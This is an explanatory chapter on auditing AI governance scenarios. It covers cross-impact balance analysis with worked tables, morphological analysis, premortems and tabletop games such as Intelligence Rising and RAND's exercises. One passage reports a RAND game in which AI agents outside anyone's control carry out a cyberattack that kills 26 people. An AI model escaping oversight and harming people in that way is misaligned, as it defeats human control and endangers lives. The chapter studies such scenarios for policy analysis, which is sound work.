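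In a causal tension, the parts of a scenario can all be true together, but one makes another less likely. Suppose a government halves its AI inspectorate's budget and the inspectorate then visits twice as many data centres. This could happen for a year or two, perhaps because software took over the paperwork. But the author needs to give a reason like this, because budget cuts normally lead to fewer inspections.

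An improbable event can be consistent with the rest of a scenario. If a treaty passes because its main opponent falls ill in the week of the vote, a reader can fairly object that the scenario depends on luck, but nothing else in it makes the illness less likely.

In "Plateau", the United States, the European Union and China pass harmonised laws during a trade war. The laws and the trade war are in tension, because governments in a trade war are reluctant to restrain their own developers, but they don't contradict each other, since rivals can pass identical laws. The wave of automated hacking in the same story frightens all three governments, which gives them a reason to restrain developers. Whether the ending is consistent depends on whether that fear outweighs their reluctance.

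Consistency is also different from plausibility and truth. *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition* (Song, Zhang and Lu, 2025) separates the consistency of energy scenarios from their feasibility and likelihood, and points out that a consistent scenario may still be politically difficult or unlikely. Even a novel about a benevolent world government can be consistent throughout. A true account of a real decade will contain plenty of tensions, so tensions in a story don't prove it false unless they amount to a contradiction.

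Song and colleagues also describe an institutional inconsistency in many energy scenarios, which combine ambitious policy targets with weak or unspecified governance. Modellers usually set the level of policy ambition from outside the model, as they might an oil price, so the numbers stay the same and still add up even if the ministry responsible lacks the staff to deliver the policy. AI scenarios run the same risk when modellers represent computing power in detail but simply assume a licensing system.

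### Comparing assumptions in pairs

An auditor can find contradictions, and the sharper tensions, by comparing assumptions two at a time. Morphological analysis, a technique for sorting through large numbers of combinations, works this way. The analyst lists the main factors, gives each a few possible values, and checks whether each pair of values from different factors could occur in the same world. One impossible pair eliminates every combination that contains it. Nine yes-or-no factors, for example, produce 512 combinations, but the analyst makes only 144 comparisons, four for each of the 36 pairs of factors.

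Comparing pairs can miss a contradiction between three assumptions. Imagine a scenario with these claims:

- The United States and China verify each other's pause in AI training.
- Neither country admits foreign inspectors.
- Neither country can monitor the other's data centres from a distance.

A scenario might claim that a pause is verified, that inspectors are kept out, and that remote monitoring doesn't work. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. A pause can be verified without inspectors if remote monitoring works, or without remote monitoring if inspectors get in. With neither, the pause can still happen, but it is unverified. Checking assumptions only in pairs would miss this contradiction, so analysts should also check at least some triplets.

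A yes-or-no verdict on each pair of assumptions is also inadequate for "Plateau". A trade war and a common law are compatible in principle, so the pair passes, but the analyst doesn't learn whether fear of hackers would be enough to overcome the rivalry.

### Adding up the influences

Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) does this kind of weighing. Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed it in 2001 and described it in full in 2006. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes it as a method for subjects such as politics and technology, where experts understand a good deal about what affects what but can seldom write it down as equations.

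The analyst chooses a set of descriptors, the factors that matter, and gives each a few possible states. "Enforcement", for instance, might be weak or strong. Experts then rate how much each state of one descriptor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). They rate only direct influences, to avoid counting the same influence twice. If public anger affects a treaty only by changing who wins elections, they rate the effect of anger on elections and of elections on the treaty, and rate the direct effect of anger on the treaty as zero.

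A scenario in CIB is a choice of one state for each descriptor. To test it, the analyst takes one descriptor at a time and adds up the ratings that the rest of the scenario gives to each of its possible states. These totals are the descriptor's impact balance. The scenario is consistent if every chosen state scores at least as high as its rivals:

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), for every descriptor j and every state l of j.

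Here zᵢ is the state of descriptor i in the scenario, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the rating for the effect of that state on state l of descriptor j. The left side is the total for descriptor j's state in the scenario, the right side is the total for any alternative state, and a tie between them passes the test.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates the rule with five people forming opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 3⁵, or 243, combinations. Their opinions also depend on one another. Tom, for example, admires Helen and tends to follow her, while Ray likes to contradict Max. Only two of the combinations fit everyone's tendencies. In one, all five are indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree with the statement and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray share an opinion in both. Neither influences the other directly, but both listen to Helen, so comparing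 only the two of them would not reveal the connection.

### A worked example with three institutions

The next example is invented and small enough to check by hand. It has three descriptors with two states each: state capacity (low or high), enforcement (weak or strong) and an international agreement on AI (none or holding). Each row of the table gives the effect of one state on the states in the columns.

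| | Enforcement weak | Enforcement strong | No agreement | Agreement holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity low | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Capacity high | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Enforcement weak | | | +2 | −2 |
| Enforcement strong | | | −1 | +1 |
| No agreement | +1 | −1 | | |
| Agreement holding | −1 | +1 | | |

The ratings reflect some ordinary beliefs. Governments that can't find out what is happening enforce rules badly. Weak enforcement damages an agreement more than strong enforcement helps it, since strong enforcement doesn't remove a country's reasons for leaving. An agreement helps enforcement a little, perhaps because its members share information. No other factor in the ratings affects capacity, so both of its states always score zero, and because they tie, capacity never fails the test.

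There are eight combinations.

| Capacity | Enforcement | Agreement | Enforcement scores (weak / strong) | Agreement scores (none / holding) | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | None | +3 / −3 | +2 / −2 | Yes |
| Low | Weak | Holding | +1 / −1 | +2 / −2 | No |
| Low | Strong | None | +3 / −3 | −1 / +1 | No |
| Low | Strong | Holding | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | No |
| High | Weak | None | −1 / +1 | +2 / −2 | No |
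| High | Weak | Holding | −3 / +3 | +2 / −2 | No |
| High | Strong | None | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 | No |
| High | Strong | Holding | −3 / +3 | −1 / +1 | Yes |

Only two combinations are consistent: low capacity with weak enforcement and no agreement, and high capacity with strong enforcement and an agreement that holds. The fourth row is the most interesting failure, because hopeful AI scenarios can easily end up assuming it. Governments are still understaffed, yet a treaty holds and somebody enforces it. This is inconsistent because strong enforcement scores −1 (−2 from low capacity and +1 from the agreement), while weak enforcement scores +1.

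Suppose the treaty comes with its own inspectors, whom the members pay and send abroad, so that enforcement depends less on each government's own staff. The auditor strengthens the effect of a holding agreement to +3 on strong enforcement and −3 on weak enforcement. In the fourth row, strong enforcement then scores −2 + 3 = +1 and weak enforcement scores −1. Low capacity, strong enforcement and a holding agreement therefore form a third consistent scenario. The other verdicts don't change.

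The verdict therefore depended on whether a treaty comes with its own inspectors. The treaty has to add at least as much to enforcement as the governments' weakness takes away, so an effect of 2, which produces a tie, would have been enough. An auditor can ask the author whether it does. The combination is defensible if the scenario includes an inspection body with money and access. If the scenario includes only signatures, the author has assumed strong enforcement without a source for it.

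An audit should also check the zeros. This matrix contains the assumption that nothing in the story makes governments more or less capable, which is strange for a world full of advanced AI. Plan A's trustworthy AI forecasters, for example, imply a positive rating from technology to state capacity, and a scenario that needs such a rating should include it explicitly.

CIB can also show where an inconsistent scenario leads. In a procedure Weimer-Jehle calls succession, the analyst moves every badly fitting descriptor to its highest-scoring state, recalculates, and repeats until nothing changes. With the original ratings, the scenario with understaffed governments and a well-enforced treaty loses first the enforcement and then the treaty. If the scenario instead starts with high capacity, weak enforcement and no agreement, enforcement improves first and an agreement follows. Capacity alone determines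 the outcome in this matrix, since all four low-capacity combinations end in the first row of the table and all four high-capacity ones end in the last.

### An audit of climate scenarios

The best-known use of CIB as an audit concerns greenhouse gas emissions. In 2000, the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 emissions scenarios, which six modelling teams had developed from four written storylines. The IPCC described all 40 as equally valid and gave none of them a probability. It relied on the storylines to keep each scenario's driving forces compatible. For example, it explained that rapid technological change would fit badly with low labour productivity and stagnant incomes.

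Schweizer, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether the storylines had done this job. *Energy Fellowship Report* summarises the results, which Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler published in full in 2012. Schweizer broke the question of whether a whole storyline is consistent into many small judgements about how one factor affects another, then used CIB to combine them. Schweizer could then score both the panel's scenarios and combinations the panel had never considered.

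The storylines varied widely in consistency. High-scoring storylines described trends that reinforce themselves, while low-scoring ones described worlds that were unstable or in transition. Schweizer concluded that, contrary to what the panel had said, the scenarios were not equally plausible as accounts of long-term trends.

The audit also found that the panel's scenarios included too few very carbon-intensive futures. Such futures were perfectly consistent and stayed so when Schweizer changed the ratings, and some might have higher emissions than any scenario in the panel's set. Schweizer suggests that people who build scenarios by intuition tend to imagine futures that resemble the present too closely.

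The most useful finding about institutions concerns A1T, a group of scenarios in which the world moves mostly to non-fossil energy and emissions end up lowest. These scenarios became substantially more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the ratings for how much globally oriented environmental policy promotes clean energy. The most hopeful scenarios in the set therefore needed effective policy to be consistent. Schweizer recommended making energy and emissions policies explicit factors in future scenarios, and later climate studies made the quality of governance an explicit factor too.

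The audit compares scenarios only with a set of ratings, so a type of future can pass every consistency test and still become less likely, for example because solar panels get cheap faster than the people supplying the ratings expected. Schweizer noted in 2010 that global emissions had been tracking the highest rates the panel considered, which seemed to support the finding about carbon-intensive futures. In the following decade, emissions growth slowed markedly.

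Another drawback of ranking scenarios by consistency is that the top ten may be near-copies that differ in one minor factor. In a commentary on the 2012 study, Kemp-Benedict judged that CIB should be useful for building the next climate scenarios, and more useful when combined with techniques that ensure variety.

### How two sets of AI scenarios came about

The two large sets of AI scenarios, from the Centre for Future Generations and the British government, were built with morphological analysis rather than CIB. Both organisations published enough about their methods for an auditor to see where they brought governance into the analysis.

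The Centre for Future Generations began with a long list of parameters that could change important decisions about AI, cut it to nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question. The questions include whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is a year ahead of everyone else, and whether a method exists for giving very capable systems their developers' goals ("scalable alignment"). Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team then discarded pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and it describes four such exclusions.

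| Excluded combination | Reason given | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A developer a year ahead of all others, an American lead over China of under a year, and no international agreement | Both leads can't exist at once | Contradiction, if the leading developer is American |
| A US–China race without automated AI research | AI would not become a national security priority | Causal claim about governments |
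| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more for policy | Relevance |
| No scalable alignment and no automated AI research | Misalignment matters less when AI is weaker | Relevance |

The two statements in the first row contradict each other only if the leading developer isn't Chinese. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, the leading American developer would not be ahead of China at all, and both statements could be true. The assumption that the leader isn't Chinese may have seemed too obvious to mention.

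The second row contains a claim about institutions. The Centre defines the race as both governments launching big projects, for example with investments of more than ten billion dollars, to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It assumes they would not do so unless AI were accelerating its own development. But the United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon without any prospect of exponential returns. By treating a race without that acceleration as unrealistic, the Centre excluded from the set a world that policymakers might want to prepare for, in which two governments spend heavily and compete hard over a technology that disappoints them.

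The other two exclusions have nothing to do with consistency. The Centre says it dropped the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse because misuse scenarios are more useful for planning, not because the combination is unlikely. That is reasonable for a planning tool, but it means readers can't assume that a combination missing from the set is incoherent.

Taken literally, the four exclusions remove 302 of the 512 combinations and leave 210. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories by discussing which differences mattered to decision-makers, so most of the narrowing after the pairwise checks relied on judgement.

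The scenarios in this set vary whether a treaty on advanced AI exists, but not what would bring one about or make it work. Two of the nine parameters concern governments: the US–China race, and a binding agreement between at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, to restrict the most advanced models. The second parameter is "yes" as soon as they establish the agreement. No parameter covers whether they keep to it, or whether governments have the staff and information to apply it. The Centre also set aside several causes of political action, such as a public backlash and the result of the 2024 American election, because they affect the future mainly through other parameters.

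That follows from the Centre's rule of choosing parameters that were as causally independent as possible. Independent factors produce more varied scenarios. But an auditor of institutions wants to see the links between factors, and the Centre's notes mention several. For example, catastrophic misuse could change the odds of a race or a treaty, and a clear front-runner would make it easier for governments to intervene. An auditor could start a CIB matrix by rating each of these links.

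The writers added much of what governments do in the scenarios while drafting them. The ban on openly publishing large models in "Plateau", for example, is not one of the nine parameters. In "Arms Race", the team first assumed that state-backed competition would lead to open conflict. Outside experts suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff, and the Centre made each possibility a separate ending. This probably improved the scenario, but readers can learn little about such later additions from a consistency check on the nine parameters. In *Advanced AI Futures*, Wolf (2025) sums up the whole set by two variables, the pace of progress and the concentration of developers, neither of which is about government.

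The Government Office for Science used a similar method. For its earlier scenarios, developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts, it chose five critical uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, making 32 combinations. Checking whether each outcome was consistent with every other reduced these to 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, which removed eight combinations that had passed the consistency check.

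For the 2026 set, the office kept these uncertainties in broadly the same form, split one of them to make six, and scored each from 1 to 5. The one it split had put job losses and the spread of AI on a single scale, and reviewers objected that this confused how widely people use AI with what it does to employment. That scale could not represent a world with wide use and few job losses. The new set includes such a world, "Augmented Growth", although the office's stated reason for adding it was to balance risks with opportunities. Combining two factors into one builds in an assumption about how they move together, and no later check can find it.

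The office's scale for global cooperation combines several things in this way. At the bottom, rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict, and supply chains break down. At the top, strategic competition continues, but nations agree on shared standards for AI and supply chains are fairly stable. The scale has no separate place for a world where countries agree on standards and then ignore them, but "Augmented Growth" comes close to describing one. In it, allies adopt common safety standards that generally keep AI secure, but it remains difficult to confirm that nations comply.

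In the small matrix above, an agreement that holds was inconsistent with weak enforcement. The British scenario might still be consistent, because allies have less reason to cheat than rivals do and companies may follow a standard to reassure their customers. But it would need some such reason, and an auditor should look for one in the text. In "Transformation Economy", another scenario in the set, AI systems are generally safe although global cooperation is weak, so something other than international agreement must be keeping them safe.

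So cooperation between countries is a varied factor in the British set too, while the state's ability to act is not.

### Whose ratings?

The most common objection to CIB is that the ratings are opinions. These opinions can change the results, as in the worked example, where changing one effect from 1 to 3 created a new consistent world. Schweizer's A1T result also depended on a single kind of judgement about policy.

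The method is less sensitive to exact ratings than it looks, because only comparisons count. Multiplying every rating by the same positive number doesn't change any verdict. Weimer-Jehle also proves that adding the same number to all of one state's ratings for another descriptor makes no difference. In the example, experts need to agree on whether low capacity harms enforcement more than a treaty helps it, but not that the harm is exactly 2. An auditor can find such comparisons by changing each rating in turn and noting which changes alter the list of consistent scenarios, and can leave the remaining ratings rough.

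Lloyd and Schweizer (2014) distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and argue that CIB is more objective than the traditional way of building scenarios, in which a group discusses the future until a story emerges. Schweizer had already championed CIB, so this is not a neutral assessment, but part of it is hard to dispute. People who disagree about a matrix can point to the cell where they differ, while people who disagree about a story may argue for hours without finding out why. This makes the procedure more open, but the ratings can still be wrong, and experts who share a blind spot will build it into the matrix.

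The choice of descriptors probably causes more error than the ratings do. If an analyst leaves out enforcement, the analysis can't show it failing, however carefully experts rate everything else. The number of ratings grows roughly with the square of the number of descriptors, so small projects can't include many, and institutional factors are easy to drop.

To reduce the work for human experts, Ross and Ross (2026) had an AI model supply the ratings in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a study of Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross told the simulated experts to be critical and not to agree too quickly, but to settle on one answer for each item. The panel chose 15 descriptors with three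 states each. These give more than 14 million combinations and require 1,890 separate ratings, which would be a heavy burden for human volunteers.

The panel also gave each rating a confidence level from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross then varied the ratings at random, by larger amounts where confidence was low and for years further away. They added random shocks, ran the system 10,000 times in five-year steps, and recorded how often each outcome appeared. A second simulated panel, with ten stakeholders such as industry and trade unions, then picked one pathway. A critic can look up the argument for any rating in the transcripts of all these discussions, which exceed 250,000 words. Ross and Ross estimate that the process takes days instead of months.

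This would be attractive for auditing AI scenarios, which go out of date quickly. An auditor could fill in a matrix overnight, change the experts and do it again. But Ross and Ross did not compare the simulated ratings with those of human experts, so their study shows that the procedure can be run but not whether its ratings are good. One model plays all five simulated experts, so they also share its mistakes. The random variations don't correct for this, because they move each rating independently. If the model overestimated what governments can do, hundreds of ratings would be skewed in the same direction, and the bias would remain after 10,000 runs.

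Asking a model how governments would respond to advanced AI also risks circularity, because the model was probably trained on many published AI scenarios and may repeat the assumptions the auditor is trying to test. Many human experts have read those scenarios too, but an auditor can recruit a few who haven't, such as a former customs inspector or a historian of arms control.

The German study also shows that an analysis can leave institutions unexplained even when they are on the list of descriptors. Policy stringency was one of the 15, but the panel decided that it should change between periods according to fixed probabilities, and Ross and Ross held it constant while the other descriptors adjusted to one another. In the chosen pathway, German climate policy stays at a medium level until 2040 and tightens in 2045 because of a random draw. Policy could therefore influence the other descriptors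 but not respond to them, even though the panel had judged that poor results on emissions lead governments to tighten policy.

### Stable worlds and unstable history

A scenario passes the CIB test only if nothing in it pushes for change, so a world in transition will fail. Suppose, in the worked example with treaty inspectors, that a holding agreement also slowly builds up governments' own capacity. The auditor adds a rating of +1 from the agreement to high capacity and −1 to low capacity. The scenario with low capacity, strong enforcement and a holding agreement is then no longer consistent, because capacity is rising. Yet this is a sound scenario that describes a few years of institution-building, and it fails the test only because conditions improve during that time.

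This matters a great deal for transformative AI because most AI scenarios are about transitions. Ross and Ross acknowledge that their random shocks only disturb a system that keeps moving toward balance, and that CIB in its current form does not model a complete break with the existing order. When selecting pathways, their simulated panel also screened out some awkward histories, such as those in which progress reverses or a large change comes in a late rush without a credible story, though both happen in real policy. The panel's description of Germany in 2025 was itself not in balance by the panel's own ratings, but the analysis started from it because it was the present.

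Inconsistent institutional arrangements can last for years. Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, the American Congress could sign treaties and borrow money but could not levy taxes or make the states obey. The arrangement was under strain throughout, but it lasted until a new constitution replaced it in 1789. Those eight years are longer than the period *AI 2027* covers, so a badly designed institution is not enough reason for an auditor to reject a scenario.

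An apparent inconsistency in history sometimes shows that the ratings are wrong or the descriptors too crude. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without any inspectors, so it seems to have held despite weak enforcement. One explanation is that most states saw little military use for such weapons. If so, the matrix lacks a descriptor for how much states want what they have given up. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme for years. Whether the agreement held depends on whether "held" means that members stayed in or that they complied. An auditor should settle this before rating anything, since an AI treaty could also stay in force while members secretly broke it.

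The steps of a succession don't reliably show the order of events either. In the version of the example with inspectors, one succession starts with low capacity, weak enforcement and an agreement that holds. If all the descriptors adjust at once, enforcement becomes strong as the agreement collapses, then both changes reverse, and the cycle repeats forever. If only the worst-fitting descriptor adjusts at each step, the agreement collapses and stays collapsed. Weimer-Jehle describes four adjustment rules, which all lead to the same set of consistent scenarios but can produce different cycles and routes. Which rule is realistic depends on whether treaties collapse faster than inspectorates improve, and the ratings contain no information about speed.

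So when a scenario fails a consistency test, the auditor should ask how long the scenario needs the tension to last and how quickly the pressure would act. In *AI 2027*, the gap between what alarmed legislators want and what Congress does has to last only a few weeks. Plan A's loosely organised Consortium has to keep making good decisions for years while its members' interests pull them apart. That gives the pressure time to act, so the author needs to name something that counteracts it, such as a lasting shared fear or a penalty for leaving.

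## Red-teaming a scenario

Checking assumptions against each other only tests the ones an auditor has already found. Red-teaming brings in other people to look for the rest. Their job is to show that the scenario's events could not happen as described, or that its conclusion doesn't follow from them. The name comes from Cold War military exercises in which a "red" team played the Soviet side and tried to defeat the planners' forces.

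A red team starts by supposing that the scenario fails and has to work out how, whereas a reviewer comments on whatever looks wrong and may find nothing. Scenario planning, by contrast, lays out several futures so that an organisation can prepare for them. For example, the Canadian think tank CIGI produced *AI National Security Scenarios* from a full-day exercise it held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025.

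AI companies also use "red-teaming" to mean trying to make a model misbehave, for instance by getting it to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the testers succeed, others can repeat the prompt and check the result. A scenario set in 2029 can't be tested this way, so a team that attacks it can only offer an argument, which the scenario's authors may reject.

### Four techniques

American intelligence analysts learn a technique called the key assumptions check, which a small group can finish in an hour or two. As in the first two steps of assumption-based planning, the group lists the premises behind its main conclusion and picks out those the conclusion requires. For each premise, members ask why they believe it, what could make it false, and whether it used to be true but no longer is. A CIA training manual gives the example of the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, when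 many people assumed the killer was a white man in a white van. The police arrested a black man and a black teenager in a blue car.

In a premortem, the group supposes that a plan has already failed and explains why. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) argued that many projects fail because people are reluctant to voice doubts during planning. McDermott (2023) recalls Klein demonstrating this at a training session by asking the audience for comments on the workshop's agenda. Nobody replied, including McDermott, who had noticed that the order of events was odd.

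In *The premortem*, Collins sets out Klein's steps. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Members separately write down every reason they can think of, including any they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or caution. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete, and the manager uses it to improve the plan. In one of Klein's cases, a previously silent team member revealed that software for planning air campaigns would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, also ask participants which failures are at all likely, which should exclude far-fetched ones such as meteor strikes.

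A premortem works well for a recommendation such as Plan A. The group might suppose that it is 2033 and the agreement between the United States and China has collapsed. A forecast has no plan that could fail, so the group supposes instead that the forecast was wrong. For the race ending of *AI 2027*, the group would suppose that it is 2031 and humans are still in charge. Some explanations would be technical, but others would probably involve institutions, such as a judge freezing the project. Running premortems on grim scenarios as well as hopeful ones helps expose the assumption that institutions are helpless.

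In devil's advocacy, one person makes the best case they can against the group's conclusion, whether or not they believe it. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to do this after failing to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. If a scenario has Congress ignore AI until 2028, the advocate collects every sign that Congress might act sooner. The method's weakness is that everyone knows the advocate is playing a part. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people produced more and better solutions after hearing a genuine dissenter than after hearing an appointed one. An auditor should try to find someone who really disagrees, such as a former congressional aide who thinks the scenario misjudges Congress.

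In a tabletop exercise, players act for governments and companies, and their decisions produce the story. Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, usually has two government teams, for the United States and China, and two company teams. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues explain the rules in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible technologies, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

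### Scenario scrutiny

In scenario scrutiny, a policy's author tries to write a plausible story in which the policy works, and keeps asking what would happen next. The AI Futures Project described the method in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* in October 2025, while working on the scenario that became Plan A. It expects the method to expose six kinds of weakness.

| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
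| Applause lights (appeals to values that nobody opposes) | A call for "democratic, multinational" AI development, with no account of how it would work |
| Bad analogies | Retraining displaced workers, as after earlier inventions, when AI could also do the jobs they would move to |
| Unexamined consequences | A plan to beat China to human-level AI that stops at the moment of victory |
| Optimistic assumptions and unfollowed incentives | Countries that sign a safety agreement and never look for a way out |
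| Inconsistencies | A pause that depends on technology nobody has built |
| Missing what's important | A law on AI companies' liability, in a story where the danger comes from a race and an AI that may be misaligned |

The group gives an example of an inconsistency from its own draft. The writers wanted the United States and China in the scenario to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, named after Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. The discovery also changed which policies they wanted governments to adopt now.

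This is good evidence that the method can find a real gap, though it comes from people who promote the method. The repair also added an institutional assumption, that a government would pay for verification technology before it had an agreement to verify. An auditor should apply the negation test to such repairs as well as to the original story.

The AI Futures Project recommends looking for incentives that actors fail to follow by asking whether the world in the story is in equilibrium. A world is in equilibrium if every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. Suppose a treaty caps the size of AI training runs, and a country could gain a decisive lead by secretly exceeding the cap with little risk of discovery. If the country complies anyway, the author has to explain why.

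The question is just as useful for scenarios with passive institutions. If most voters in a scenario are frightened of AI and an election is six months away, some candidate has a strong reason to promise a crackdown. If every candidate avoids the subject, the scenario needs an explanation, perhaps that both parties depend on donations from AI companies.

A reader objected that governments often don't follow their incentives, citing President Trump's tariffs and incoherent export controls. The reader thought it was a mistake to treat a country as a rational actor unless it has consistently behaved like one. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that equilibrium is a sanity check, not a claim about the real world. A plan is weaker if it works only when a major actor behaves against its own interests, but an author can answer by arguing that the actor probably will. The original essay also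 allows for ignorance and coordination failures if the author makes them explicit.

The reply seems right, but it leaves open whose incentives matter. A tariff that makes a country poorer may still help the president who imposes it, so an auditor should ask about the incentives of the people who make the decision. This makes the check more realistic but also easier to pass, because an author can nearly always think of some private motive that fits. The auditor should look for evidence of the motive outside the scenario, for example in what the same person did in a similar situation.

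Another reader pointed out that, besides incentives, every concrete scenario makes unstated assumptions about authority: who may decide, who can overrule whom, and who is expected to comply without enforcement. An official may badly want to stop a training run but have no legal power to do so. The equilibrium question covers such limits only in passing, so an auditor should ask about them separately.

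The AI Futures Project acknowledges that scenarios have several drawbacks. Readers may get stuck on details, busy officials may not have time for a long story, and authors may become too confident or too attached to one future. It also treats scenario scrutiny as a minimum standard. Policymakers can reasonably require every proposal to meet that standard, but meeting it isn't enough reason to adopt a proposal.

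Scenario writers usually want the policy they describe to succeed, so they may test it less rigorously in the areas they know least about. The day after the scenario *Plan A* was published, its co-author Thomas Larsen published a list of further research. In it, he says the team is especially uncertain about how the United States would govern itself in the scenario, partly because the subject is further outside the team's expertise (Larsen, 2026). US governance would be a sensible place for an outside red team to start.

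### What governments do in the games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Governments mostly reacted to events, and some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI systems together, at least one party usually defected. No team delayed releasing such a system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

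Some of these results come partly from the rules. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments act early. A government with two policy actions in two years can do about one big thing a year. An American team that tries to nationalise a company may have to pass extra checks, which represent resistance from Congress or the courts. These are reasonable rules for a short game, but an author who cites the game as evidence that governments are slow is partly citing the designers' opinion.

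The players' refusal to delay is more informative, because the rules allowed a delay and many players knew a lot about AI safety. But they were trying to win a game, and nobody would die if they were wrong. A real chief executive might be more careful, or might have more to lose by waiting.

In RAND's "Day After AGI" games, 10 to 16 players spend two hours as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one game. A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out.

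Before the players knew that a rogue AI was responsible, their advice depended on whom they suspected. If it was China, they thought the United States should respond forcefully and be ready for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They doubted that the government could do both. A scenario in which governments respond well to a rogue AI therefore assumes that they identify it quickly. Readers can easily miss this assumption because they have usually known about the AI from the start.

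In another of RAND's games, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach human-level AI within a year, and then an American company claims to have reached it and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the game. Some players thought the first country to develop such AI would gain an advantage over the others. They favoured aggressive measures, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who were more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. An author's belief about technology can thus bring with it an assumption that the government will act much faster than normal.

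RAND's games can't show whether governments would act before a crisis, because each one begins with a crisis. Smith and colleagues designed the series this way because they expect American policy on human-level AI to develop mainly through such incidents. Playing more of these games won't test that expectation. Girven, of RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

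### What a game can show about a real state

A game can show that something is possible. If one player finds a way to train a banned model without breaking the wording of a treaty, the treaty has a loophole, even if no other player notices it. Games can also show what decision-makers would need to know, as the Los Angeles attack did.

Games are much worse at showing how likely an outcome is. If 30 of 43 groups signed a treaty, that would not mean real governments had a 70 percent chance of signing one, since all the groups would have had the same rules and similar players. Games also don't test whether a government could carry out its decisions. In all four runs of the Los Angeles game, players asked whether the United States could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale, a question only engineers and the agencies involved could answer.

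The choice of players also adds assumptions. By RAND's count, 50 people took part in those four runs, and 17 of them were current or former government officials. Eleven of the 17 were in the same run. In another run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. RAND wanted a broad range of people, which makes sense for collecting ideas, but the decisions of mostly junior analysts are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do.

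Most players of Intelligence Rising were young, educated and from Europe or North America. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Players tended to portray China as steady and careful about safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they became more accepting of China winning the race, especially if an agreement protected Western states' autonomy. They also found that many players were less comfortable playing China than Western countries, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. The games' cautious China may therefore mostly reflect how Westerners who worry about AI would run the country.

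The record of the games has a similar problem. It relies on the memories of three facilitators who also helped design the game and wrote the paper with one other author. They filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games.

The AI Futures Project says its tabletop exercise produces stories roughly in equilibrium, because players follow the incentives of their roles. This depends on how well the players understand those incentives. The stories also depend on the starting conditions, and at least one exercise began with an American government that was more worried about AI, and more competent, than one of the players expected the real one to be.

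Organisers can recruit players more widely. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a forum post, points to five exercises that Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice organised to test American democratic institutions against an authoritarian president. The 175 participants included Republicans, Democrats and independents, some of whom had served in the first Trump administration. An auditor with a smaller budget could run the same game twice with very different groups. If the government behaves differently the second time, its behaviour in the first game may have come from the players.

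### Finding the point where rules fail

An auditor can also stress-test an institution's written rules without any players. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) did this for five universities in Western Australia, using 133 of their public documents and 15 scenarios. The scenarios formed five sets of three, and the AI took over more of a familiar activity with each scenario in a set. In one set, it first helped a student draft an assignment, then produced the assignment, and finally completed a semester's work by itself.

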